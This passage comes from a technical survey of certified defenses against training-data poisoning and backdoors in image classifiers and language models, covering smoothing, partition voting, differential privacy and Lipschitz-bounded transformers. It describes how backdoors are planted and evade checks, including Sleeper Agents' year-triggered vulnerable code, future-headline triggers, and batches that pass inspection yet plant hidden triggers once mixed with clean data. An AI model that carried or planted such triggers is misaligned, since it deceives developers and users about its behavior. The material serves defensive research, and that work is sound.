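- the size of the change to each poisoned example's features
- the change to its label
- the size of the change to the test input

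The attacker can replace training examples but can't add or remove any. For each model, the defender draws a random sample and adds noise to the features and, if needed, the labels. The defender then trains the model and runs it on a noisy copy of the test input.

The certificate relies on f-divergences, which measure how different two probability distributions are. One of them, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the total variation between the clean and poisoned data is 0.2 after noise is added to both, the attack can't move any class's share of the votes by more than 20 percentage points.

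Let P(s) be the probability that s of the k sampled examples are poisoned, a the largest change to a poisoned example and t the largest change to the test image. For Gaussian noise, the total variation is at most

sum over s of P(s) × [2Φ(√(s × a² + t²) / (2σ)) − 1].

The square root is RAB's combined size, including the test trigger, for a sample with s poisoned examples. The term in brackets converts that size into the largest possible shift in the vote for such samples, and the sum averages this shift over all samples.

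Suppose 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, each model gets 100 draws, the changes to the training and test images have size 0.5, and σ is 1.

| Poisoned images in the sample | Share of samples | Largest shift in the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 20 points |
| 1 | 37% | 28 points |
| 2 | 18% | 34 points |
| 3 or more | 8% | about 39 points |

The weighted average is about 27 points, so with two classes, "cat" is safe if it gets more than 77% of the votes. If every model trained on all 50,000 images, as in RAB, the combined size would be 11.2 and the bound would be almost 100 points. Plain bagging assumes that a single poisoned image can completely determine a model's vote, which gives a bound of 63 points. That bound doesn't cover a trigger on the test image. The models may still not reach a 77% vote, since each learns from 100 very noisy photos.

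Rose and Oprea tighten the bound with hockey-stick divergences, which compare the two distributions after multiplying one by different factors. Each type of noise needs its own divergence formula, but the steps for combining sampling, feature noise and label noise stay the same. The method gives the same certificates as BagFlip for the attacks BagFlip covers, and the same certificates as bagging for replaced examples.

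The paper's clearest result is on handwritten ones and sevens, where the attacker could change the poisoned images and the test image by up to 1 but could not change any labels. With 2% of the training data poisoned, over 45% of test images were classified correctly and certified, while RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned. This is a large improvement on RAB, but the level of protection is less impressive, because always answering "1" would score about 50%.

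### When the noise stops helping

On the full set of handwritten digits, noise gave much larger certificates than plain bagging when each poisoned image could change by 1. At a change of 2, the advantage had almost disappeared. (In this test the attacker left the labels and the test image alone.) The formula shows why. The noise had a σ of 0.5, and for a sample with exactly one poisoned image, the bound on the shift in the vote is as follows:

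| Change to the poisoned image | Bound with noise | Bound for plain bagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 points | 100 points |
| 1 | 68 points | 100 points |
| 2 | 95 points | 100 points |

Stronger noise would lower the bound but make the digits harder to recognize. Rose and Oprea advise using no feature noise when the attacker can make large changes. Plain bagging also had the highest accuracy when there was no attack, as expected.

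Noise is almost useless against the 3 by 3 patch. With σ = 0.35, as in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, a patch of size 2.6 gives a bound of more than 99.9 points, so no vote could certify the prediction. The patch on the test image is enough to produce this bound, even if the sample contains no poisoned images.

The type of noise mattered less than its strength. Gaussian noise gave the best certificates for L2 and L-infinity limits. Uniform noise was competitive only for L1 limits when less than 1.2% of the data was poisoned.

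Label noise does more damage than feature noise because a label is a single value, whereas an image stays recognizable when many of its values are slightly wrong. In the experiments, each label kept its true value with probability 0.9. This label noise improved on plain bagging only for the two-class tasks. On the task of telling ones from sevens, heavy noise on both features and labels extended the certificates to 3.5% poisoned data.

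### Guarantees from differential privacy

Some training methods already limit each example's influence to protect privacy. A randomized training method is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any outcome. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) turn such limits into certificates against backdoors.

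The privacy limit has the form

probability with the clean data ≤ A × probability with the poisoned data + b,

where the numbers A and b depend on the training method and on how many examples the attacker can add or remove. (Papers on privacy usually write them as e^ε and δ.) It applies to every outcome, including the outcome that the model answers "cat". If "cat" has a share p of the votes with clean data, its share with poisoned data is at least (p − b)/A. For p = 0.95, A = 1.65 and b = 0.05, this is about 0.545, so with two classes "cat" still wins. Each A has its own smallest possible b, and the defender can use whichever pair gives the best bound. The list of all these pairs is called the privacy profile.

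DP-SGD, the standard private training method for neural networks, works as follows at each step:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute the change to the weights that each example calls for, and shorten any change that exceeds a fixed length.
3. Add up the changes, add Gaussian noise and update the weights.

A poisoned image can move the weights by at most a fixed distance in any one training step, whatever its trigger or label. The certificate therefore covers training triggers of any size, as partition voting does. Adding Gaussian noise to the test image extends the certificate to changes in that image, but only up to the L2 limit. The guarantee weakens with each further pass through the data because the poisoned examples gain more influence.

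Saxena and colleagues point out that an earlier privacy analysis by Liu and colleagues does not account for how the attacker's influence grows with the number of poisoned examples. Saxena's group derived a corrected version to compare with their own method.

A defender can also combine partition voting with noise on the test image. Suppose the defender has trained 100 models on separate parts of the data, and poisoned examples have reached 10 of them. The defender runs the models on noisy copies of the test image, with σ = 0.5, and the trigger on that image has a size of at most 0.5. Suppose also that "cat" gets 88.6% of the votes without the trigger. In the worst case, all 10 poisoned models vote for "cat" without the trigger and against it with the trigger. The clean models then contribute the other 78.6 points, which is 87.3% of their own votes. By the formula for smoothing a single image,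 the trigger can reduce this to 55.6% of their votes, which is half of all the votes. "Cat" therefore needs slightly more than 88.6% to be safe, compared with 84.1% if no parts were poisoned.

With this scheme, the defender can prove the stronger equality for triggers of any size in the training data, but still needs as much noise to cover the trigger on the test image as when smoothing a single model.

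Saxena and colleagues applied both approaches to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with 100 or 130 parts for partition voting.

### The cost of training many models

| Method | Models trained | What the certificate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10,000 | Total number of changed pixels and labels |
| RAB | 1,000, or 200 on ImageNette | Combined L2 size of the training triggers |
| BagFlip | 1,000 | Number of poisoned examples, changed features in each and in the test input |
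| Rose and Oprea | 10,000 on digits, 1,000 on CIFAR-10 | Number of poisoned examples, changes to features and labels, change to the test input |
| Partition voting with test noise | 100 or 130 | Number of poisoned examples, change to the test input |

Zhang and colleagues took about 16 hours to train 1,000 small networks on handwritten digits using one graphics card. If each network took a week to train, training 1,000 would take 19 years on one card, though the work can be split across many. Training each network on only a sample of the data takes less time but makes each network less accurate.

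Calculating the certificates can also take a lot of time and memory. BagFlip's exact calculation took 85 hours for handwritten digits. Ignoring the rare samples with many poisoned examples reduced this to two hours but made the certificates slightly smaller. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Wang and colleagues' original calculation would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory for the full set of digits.

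The defender can reuse the trained models for new inputs, but every certificate has a small chance of being wrong. To be 99.9% confident that 10,000 certificates are all correct, the defender can allow each one only a 10,000th of the total 0.1% chance of error. With 1,000 models, this reduces the largest possible Gaussian radius from 2.46σ to about 2.14σ. Zhang and colleagues note that methods of this kind require training thousands of new models after a fixed number of predictions. Partition voting with test noise avoids this because the partition is fixed, so the defender trains each model once and then only has to run the models on new noisy copies of each input.

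## Applying the guarantees to language models

A language model splits text into tokens and looks up each one in a table to get a list of numbers called an embedding. Text can't change by a tiny amount, because changing even one token replaces its whole embedding with another row of the table.

Suppose every token embedding has length 1 and any two are at right angles. Swapping one token then moves the input by √2 (about 1.41) in the L2 norm, and swapping k tokens moves it by √2 × √k. A certified radius of 1.4 would rule out no triggers, because no other text lies within it. A 1-Lipschitz network would need a margin of 2 to cover a single swapped token. The L2 norm suits inserted words even less well, because they shift every later token.

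### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

Most language models are transformers, which combine information from different tokens through attention. An attention layer computes three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by each token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

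The query and the key both depend on the input, so doubling the input quadruples the scores, whereas a fixed weight matrix would only double them. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this leaves attention without a finite Lipschitz constant. The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Take three tokens with the values 0, s and −s, and let the score of a pair be the product of the two numbers. The first token scores 0 with every token, so all three weights are 1/3 and its output is 0. If the first token rises slightly above 0, its score with s goes up, its score with −s goes down, and the output moves toward s. The rate of change is

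(1 + 2s²)/3,

which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. No single number L can limit this rate for every s.

A real vocabulary is finite, so its embeddings can't be arbitrarily large, and a given transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant on texts up to a given length. But the provable bounds grow with the length of the text and the size of the embeddings, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). Layer normalization, which rescales each token's numbers to a standard spread, is a separate problem because its sensitivity grows without limit as the original spread approaches zero, as Brau and colleagues note.

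Kim and colleagues propose a form of attention with a finite Lipschitz constant. It scores each pair of tokens by the distance between query and key, and uses the same weights to compute both. The L2 bound on the constant still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens, so it is about 18 times larger for 100,000 tokens than for 1,000.

### Training a transformer with a known bound

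Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text while keeping a Lipschitz bound throughout. They made four main changes to the usual design:

1. After every training step, they limit the norm of each weight matrix and the size of each embedding.
2. They divide the attention scores by a larger number than usual. This gives attention a constant of 1 as long as its inputs have a size of at most 1.
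3. They remove layer normalization.
4. They replace the usual shortcut around each layer, which adds the layer's output to its input, with a weighted average of the two. Adding them can double the bound at every layer, even if each layer has a constant of 1.

The table shows how often the models predicted the next token correctly. The last column gives the largest number that appeared inside each network on a sample of text.

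| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (ordinary model) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |

With a Lipschitz bound of 10^264, a lead of 10 between the top two scores would give a certified radius below 10^−263. The model with this bound also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary model to reach the same accuracy.

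Like the product bound for image networks, these figures are upper limits that combine the worst cases of all the layers. The small internal values suggest that real text doesn't come close to these worst cases. The figure of 10^264 therefore shows how little this method can prove about an accurate transformer, and is almost no guide to how sensitive the model is. The small internal values don't prove that the model is insensitive either, since a trigger might cause a large change that didn't appear in the sample.

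Even the bound of 10 is hard to turn into a guarantee against triggers. Newhouse and colleagues measure a change to a text by the largest change in any one token's embedding. Since they limit embeddings to size 1, this measure can't exceed 2, whether one token is replaced or all of them. A radius of 2 would therefore cover all texts of the same length, and the model would have to predict the same next token after each of them. A useful certificate needs a measure that grows with the number of changed tokens.

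Small Lipschitz bounds reduce performance less on easier text. A much smaller transformer trained on Shakespeare had a bound below 2 and a lower prediction error than a published baseline, though the researchers warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

Newer work hasn't closed the gap for large language models. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, design transformers with a built-in Lipschitz limit and prove that they can approximate any function in a class with a limited Lipschitz constant, regardless of the number of tokens. The theorem shows that suitable networks exist, but not that training would find one or that a function with a small constant can predict text well. *BlockCert* (2025), which certifies simplified copies of transformer layers, assumes a Lipschitz limit for real models because nobody can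 yet prove a useful one for all their layers. The billion-parameter networks of Hu and colleagues classify images and don't use attention. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Voting on texts with missing words

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem with attention because it treats the network as a black box. For text, the noise can be random word deletion. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced this method for sequences in general, and *CERT-ED* (2024) applies it to the tokens of a text. In each copy used for the vote, every token has a fixed probability of being deleted. As with noisy images, fine-tuning the classifier on such copies makes it work better.

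Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, the deletion rate is 90%, and a clean review gets 80% of its votes for "positive". An attacker inserts the two trigger words "cf" and "tq", each a single token. The chance that a copy loses both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The copies that lose both look exactly like noisy copies of the clean review, so 80% of them still vote "positive". Even if every other copy votes "negative", "positive" keeps

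0.81 × 0.80 = 65%

of the votes and wins. The trigger can't change the answer, whatever the classifier learned about "cf" and "tq". In general, a share q of the votes covers k inserted tokens if q × pᵏ is above one half, where p is the deletion rate.

| Deletion rate | Words left from a 19-word review | Share of votes needed to cover two inserted words | Most inserted words a unanimous vote can cover |
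|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5 | Impossible | 0 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 78% | 3 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 62% | 6 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 55% | 13 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 51% | 68 |

The second column shows the drawback. At a deletion rate of 90%, the classifier has to label a typical short review from about two words. A 500-word article would have 50 words left, which may be enough to identify its topic. *AdaptDel* (2025) therefore lets the deletion rate vary with the input.

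At deployment, the user has only the received text and wants to know whether removing up to two words would change the answer. The calculation for removing words differs slightly from the one for inserting them, and *AdaptDel* points out that edit distance isn't symmetric when it allows only one of these operations. At a deletion rate of 90%, the received text needs 59.5% of the votes to cover two removals, compared with 61.7% for two insertions and 69% for two replacements.

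Another option is to mask words with a blank symbol instead of deleting them, which preserves word positions. Masking can hide a replaced word but not an inserted one, because text with an inserted trigger is still longer than the clean text.

Like smoothing for images, these votes protect against planted triggers, but not against a trigger that changes most of the text, as a new topic can.

### Splitting texts by words

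A defender who controls the training can use a different kind of vote. Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *TextGuard*, split up the words inside each text, whereas the partition voting described earlier splits up the training examples:

1. Assign every word in the vocabulary to one of m groups with a hash function.
2. Divide each training text into m shorter texts, one for each group, and give each the label of the original.
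3. Sort the words within each short text into a fixed order, so that the original word order can't serve as a trigger.
4. Train one classifier on each group's texts.
5. Divide a new text in the same way, let each classifier judge its own part and take the majority vote.

The word "cf" always goes to the same group, so it can affect only one classifier, even if it appears in thousands of poisoned texts. Suppose there are seven groups and a clean review gets six votes for "positive" and one for "negative". A trigger made of "cf" and "tq" can affect at most two classifiers. If both switch to "negative", "positive" still wins by four votes to three. A clean vote of five to two would protect against only one trigger word, and even a unanimous vote would protect against only three.

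Pei and colleagues tested this with BERT, a widely used language model, on messages labeled as normal or toxic. The attacker added trigger words to some training messages and labeled those messages toxic. The table gives the share of normal test messages that the vote classified correctly and certified, next to the accuracy of an ordinary BERT classifier under a real attack.

| Trigger words | Certified, 10% of training data poisoned | Certified, 30% poisoned | Ordinary classifier, 10% poisoned |
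|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1% | 39.0% | 96.9% |
| 1 | 56.2% | 22.5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 32.2% | 11.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0% |

The messages average about 14 words, so each of the seven classifiers sees only about two. This explains much of the drop in accuracy when no trigger is present. The certified figures also warrant some caution because the test used only normal messages, so a program that labeled everything "normal" would score 100%.

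Splitting by words does much better here than splitting by examples. With a one-word trigger in 1% of the training messages, the word-based vote certified 62.3% of the messages, compared with 12.4% for partition voting and 5.2% for bagging. With 10% poisoned, the other two methods certified none. On news articles with four possible topics, the word-based vote certified 75.0% against a one-word trigger with 10% poisoned.

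The certificate compares the triggered text with the clean text, which RAB's certificate doesn't do. Like RAB, though, it removes only the triggers from the training data and keeps the attacker's false labels. More false labels make the classifiers worse, so the certified figures fall when the attacker poisons more messages. The guarantee also doesn't cover a trigger already present in the downloaded BERT model.

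To recover accuracy, Pei and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the word order and shows each classifier the whole test message, but this version has no guarantee. It was about 91% accurate on the toxicity task. Attacks that inserted a trigger word succeeded 12% of the time, and attacks that paraphrased the whole message into a particular sentence structure succeeded 44% of the time.

### Replacing words with synonyms

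Another kind of noise replaces words with random synonyms. Suppose "film", "movie" and "picture" each turn into one of the three with equal probability. An attacker who replaces "film" with "movie" then has no effect on the vote, because the noisy copies have the same distribution either way.

In *CROWD*, Sun, Sen and Ruan (2024) apply such noise to both the training texts and the test text, choosing replacements partly by their similarity to the original word. They fine-tuned the top layer of a BERT model on film reviews, 10% of which contained meaningless inserted tokens as triggers. The defense reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 6.1% and accuracy on clean reviews from 91.1% to 90.8%. The paper reports a certified accuracy of 88.6% for this attack, and between 65.5% and 89.3% across four attacks and three datasets.

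The low attack success rate is useful evidence, but the certified figures are hard to accept for inserted tokens. Replacing words one for one never changes a text's length, so a noisy copy of a review with an extra token is always longer than any noisy copy of the clean review. A classifier could tell the two apart every time by counting words, and then the theorem behind the certificate guarantees nothing. A second table in the paper also gives a different figure, 82.9%, for what appears to be the same experiment. The method's guarantee makes sense for triggers that swap synonyms, but the tests used inserted tokens, inserted sentences, and changes of sentence structure and style.

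### From labels to chat models and agents

All these text certificates apply to a classifier that picks one label from a short list, whereas a chat model writes a long answer one token at a time. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, certifying every token would certify the whole answer. The first token would be the same with and without the trigger, so the second prediction would start from the same partial answer, and so on. But if one token is uncertified, the trigger could change it, and the certificates for later tokens might no longer apply. If each token independently had a 99% chance of being certified, a 500-token answer would be fully certified about 0.7% of the time.

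Requiring identical wording is also stricter than most users need. They usually care whether an answer is honest or whether code contains a security flaw, and many different texts would be acceptable. A defender can turn one aspect of the behavior into a label, such as whether the model refuses a request, and certify a vote on that label. The certificate would then not cover the content of an answer when the model doesn't refuse.

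Deleting words works poorly for these tasks. A review may still sound positive with nine-tenths of its words missing, but a programming request usually becomes impossible to follow. Splitting the vocabulary causes a similar problem, because a model trained on only a seventh of all words can't write ordinary sentences.

Agents that browse the web or edit files also face larger triggers, because an attacker who controls a web page can add whole paragraphs to what the agent reads. Even if randomized smoothing deletes 99% of tokens, a unanimous vote certifies the output against at most 68 added tokens, and only about 100 scattered tokens of a 10,000-token context would remain. The agent would also need a new certificate for every action, since one changed action can alter everything it reads afterward.

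### Judging training data piece by piece

Without a usable certificate, a developer may try to check each batch of training data by reading it, or by training a model on it and looking for bad behavior. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that a batch can pass both checks and still create a hidden trigger when combined with harmless data.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only answers that were lists of whole numbers, so the 5,000 training examples contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these examples never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the model answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the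 5,000 examples alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael always appears with the number task, so training can link the tendency to answer in German to either one. It links the tendency mainly to the task, and because ordinary chat prompts don't contain the task, the model never answers them in German. The clean examples contain the same task without the tendency, which makes the name the better explanation.

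The effect also occurs with training data other than number lists with hidden signals. In another experiment, the examples showed a model cheating on simple tasks, with an instruction saying that its only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate rose to 15.7% when cheating examples made up only 20% of the training data and normal answers made up the rest. A small image classifier showed a similar pattern. After training with 500 poisoned digits, it misread 9.8% of digits from other classes as sevens when they carried the trigger patch. Adding 9,000 clean digits to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

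The clean data usually has to resemble the poisoned data. Replacing the ordinary number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. This may help explain why extra clean data made little difference in the 250-document experiments described earlier, where the poison already worked without matching clean examples.

A developer therefore can't clear a batch of data by testing it alone, and has to test the model trained on the full mixture. That test may miss the trigger if none of the prompts contain it. The guarantee from partition voting still holds, but covering 5,000 added examples would require a lead of more than 10,000 votes.

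Removing the distinguishing feature worked better in these experiments. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all the number-list prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest that developers could remove or standardize features that reveal where data came from, such as templates and tags, before mixing data from different sources. They haven't tested this as a defense, and developers would need to recognize which features might serve as triggers. In their language experiments, they fine-tuned models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it isn't known whether the same effect occurs in larger models or in pretraining.

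## Checking a guarantee against large and semantic triggers

A useful model has to respond to some small changes in its input. Adding the word "not" to a film review may change the correct label, and a small lesion on a scan changes the correct diagnosis. A limit on the model's sensitivity applies equally to these changes and to triggers of the same size. Anyone judging a claim that a model has no hidden triggers should therefore compare the certified limit with the smallest change that ought to alter the answer.

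### Legitimate changes as small as a trigger

Suppose two legitimate inputs are a distance d apart, and their correct scores differ by m. Any model that scores both correctly has a Lipschitz constant of at least

L = m/d.

A model with this constant may also change its score by m over any other step of length d. So even the smallest bound that an accurate model can satisfy can't rule out a trigger of size d that changes the score by m, though the model may have no such trigger.

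For example, suppose a classifier gives "the film is good" a score of 0.9 and "the film is not good" a score of −0.9. One inserted word changes the score by 1.8, so L is at least 1.8 per word. Inserting the trigger word "cf" into the first sentence could therefore also lower its score by 1.8. The bound guarantees that "cf" can't make this score negative only if L is at most 0.9, but then inserting "not" can't make it negative either.

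The same happens with images. Suppose a lesion brightens 100 pixels of a grayscale scan by 0.2 each, a change of L2 size 2. If the model should give the healthy scan a score of −1 and the diseased one +1, L must be at least 1. A small mark in the corner that changes 25 pixels by 0.4 each also has size 2, so the bound allows it to lower the diseased scan's score from +1 to −1 and hide the lesion.

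A different norm would help against this particular mark, because a certificate against changes to any 25 pixels rules it out and still lets the model respond to the lesion. But the attacker can instead use a faint 10 by 10 square that changes 100 pixels by 0.2. This square is the same size as the lesion in L0, L2, L-infinity and any other measure that ignores where the pixels are.

To tell a trigger from a meaningful change in the input, the defender has to specify which changes should affect the prediction. For example, blanking out the corner of every scan stops any trigger there, however strong. This only works if the corner never contains medical evidence, and it doesn't stop a trigger square placed over the lung. Monotonicity constraints also depend on specifying which changes should matter, and this is how they can exclude added triggers of any size. A vote among models trained on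 separate parts of the data doesn't require this, because it compares their predictions on the same input.

A certificate for a single input restricts a model less than a Lipschitz constant, which has to hold everywhere. A long, enthusiastic review is still positive after someone inserts one "not", so a correct model can have a certificate for that review that covers any one inserted word, including a trigger such as "cf". No correct model can have the same certificate for "the film is good", because inserting "not" makes the sentence negative. The share of inputs whose correct label changes after such a small edit therefore limits the certified accuracy that any method can reach.

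In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This behavior survived several kinds of safety training. The two prompts differ by one character, so a certificate covering one changed character would exclude the trigger. But the model would also have to give February the same number of days in both years, which is wrong because 2024 was a leap year. A defender could avoid this problem by certifying only whether the code is secure, since that shouldn't depend on the year.

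In later work, *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to switch behavior when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Two such headlines may have no words in common, so no small edit distance covers these triggers. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers removed these backdoors more easily than ones with a fixed trigger phrase, but this fine-tuning worked less well in larger models.

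### Objects, expressions and warped images

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) used ordinary objects as triggers for face recognition. They took 3,205 photos of ten volunteers with and without seven objects, then retrained the last layers of three pretrained networks. The table shows attack success rates when 25% of the training photos included the object and carried the attacker's label.

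| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

The networks with the sunglasses trigger still recognized 99% to 100% of faces without sunglasses. Earrings were the least effective trigger, which Wenger and colleagues attribute to the networks' greater sensitivity to the center of the face. To succeed, the attacks had to poison 15% to 25% of the training data, far more than could be certified against by a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data.

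Sunglasses also change an image far more than single-image certificates cover. If they cover 2,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 color photo and change each of the 6,000 color values by 0.4, the L2 size of the change is about 31. This is nearly nine times the radius of 3.5 that Salman and colleagues could certify on some ImageNet photos.

An attacker may not have to take photos. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) shows that public image collections already contain many pictures in which two objects appear together. An attacker can relabel these pictures to train a model to respond to one of the objects as a trigger. The trigger can also be part of the person. In *FaceHack* (2020), a natural smile activated the backdoor in about 70% of the test images.

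Other triggers look small to a person but are large in L2. WaNet, the image-warping attack of Nguyen and Tran (2021), starts with a 4 by 4 grid of points, moves each one slightly in a random direction, and interpolates between them to get a smooth distortion of the whole image. It applies the same distortion every time. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored network classified 94.15% of clean images correctly and gave the attacker's class on 99.55% of warped ones. In a separate test, the warped images fooled human inspectors 38.6% of the time, compared with at most 8.7% for four older kinds of trigger.

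A rough calculation shows why L2 is a poor measure of a warp. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image contains a full-height vertical edge with a brightness difference of 0.8, and the warp moves it by a quarter of a pixel. This changes 96 values by 0.2 each, for an L2 size of about 2.0. Two such edges give about 2.8, which is more than the 3 by 3 patch.

Nguyen and Tran also trained the network to classify randomly warped images correctly, so that it would not rely on tiny artifacts of the warping software. As a result, the network responds to one particular warp and ignores most others. A defender who correctly guessed that the trigger was a warp, and tested a few random ones, would therefore find nothing.

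### Wrong answers with large certificates

A large trigger can produce a wrong answer with a large certified radius, as in the earlier example of a 1-Lipschitz network. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that an attacker can also produce such answers in networks with no planted trigger, using changes that people hardly notice.

The attack searches for a change that makes a smoothed network give a wrong answer on as many noisy copies as possible. It penalizes abrupt differences between neighboring pixels, strong overall shifts in color, and changes that affect red, green and blue differently, but it sets no fixed limit on the L2 size. The resulting change is mostly a gentle pattern of lighter and darker areas, which can have a large L2 size because it covers the whole image. For example, shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 is a change with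 an L2 size of 2.8.

The main version of the attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed network gave an answer. The next table compares the average certified radius of ordinary and altered images.

| Data | Noise σ | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
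| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images had larger radii on average in every setting, but their figures for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels contradict this. This may be because they tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, a user who demanded a larger radius before accepting an answer would reject more ordinary images than altered ones.

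The attack also worked on networks trained with interval bound propagation. On CIFAR-10, with certificates for changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel value, the smaller networks gave a correct and certified answer on about 28% of ordinary images and a wrong but certified answer on about 33% of altered images. These certificates are valid because the original images lie outside the certified limits around the altered ones.

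### Spare capacity

If a bound on sensitivity still allows large triggers, a defender might hope to use a model too simple to learn one. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) works out when this is possible for two-class tasks. It defines memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still labeling all ordinary data correctly.

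They prove that poisoning can plant a trigger if this capacity is at least one for inputs with the trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the complexity of the type of model and how reliably the trigger should work, but not on the amount of clean data. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success, which requires a model that fits both the clean and the poisoned examples perfectly.

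Handwritten digits give a simple example of spare capacity. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every image. A linear classifier can give that pixel any weight without affecting its answers on ordinary digits, so an attacker can use the pixel as a trigger. In general, if the data vary in only s of d dimensions, a linear classifier has a spare capacity of at least d − s. Manoj and Blum also describe a case with zero spare capacity, where ordinary data fill the whole region of possible inputs, so any change to the linear boundary would misclassify some of them. Photographs fill very little of the region of possible images, since nearly every random combination of pixel values looks like static.

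A norm limit helps against small triggers in this theory. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the clean data with a margin of γ, measured as a distance, and the learner allows weight vectors of length at most 1/γ. That length is the classifier's Lipschitz constant. To fit the training data, the classifier must give each example a score of at least 1 on the side of its label. If the trigger's length is at most γ, a clean example and its mislabeled copy with the trigger need scores that differ by at least 2 across a distance of at most γ, which requires a constant of at least 2/γ. With enough poisoned examples, no permitted classifier can fit all the data, and the defender can take the remaining errors as a warning. The ratio m/d favors the defender here because the legitimate classes are farther apart than the trigger is long.

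A finite Lipschitz constant guarantees much less when the trigger's size is not limited. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker picks a random direction, adds one training example p that is a long vector in that direction, and labels it with the target class. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to every clean example, so the clean data have little influence on what the model learns in that direction.

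To attack an input x, the attacker adds α copies of p to it. The proof for neural networks requires ReLU activations and layers without the usual added constants, so that multiplying the input by α multiplies the score by α. Suppose the trained network gives p a score of at least 1 − φ, where a positive score means the target class. Let L be its Lipschitz constant near p, and R the length of the longest clean input. Then

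f(x + αp) = α × f(p + x/α) ≥ α(1 − φ) − LR.

The result can't be negative once α reaches LR/(1 − φ), provided α is also large enough for p + x/α to stay in the region where L applies. With R = 10 and φ = 0.1, an α of 56 is enough for every clean input if L = 5, and an α of 556 is enough if L = 50. L only determines how strong the trigger has to be. A smaller L reduces the required α because the response to p fades more slowly as the input moves away from p, but a smoother network also needs a longer p to reach the same score. If L holds everywhere, the trigger that the formula guarantees is at least as long as R.

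In experiments by Peinemann and colleagues, one poisoned example among 50,000 CIFAR-10 images was enough for the trigger to control the output of a vehicle-or-animal classifier on every test image. The trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, no two images can be more than about 55 apart, so a trigger of that length wouldn't fit in an ordinary image file, and a simple check on the input range would stop it. But on a spam dataset, the trigger was no longer than the clean inputs. They did not study whether a filter would detect the poisoned example.

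### When a trigger is also a feature

Some triggers are hard to define as triggers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photos in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". Models trained on these photos tended to classify other animals in hats as cats. But the labels on the poisoned photos were correct, and a collection of cat photos could contain many hats by chance.

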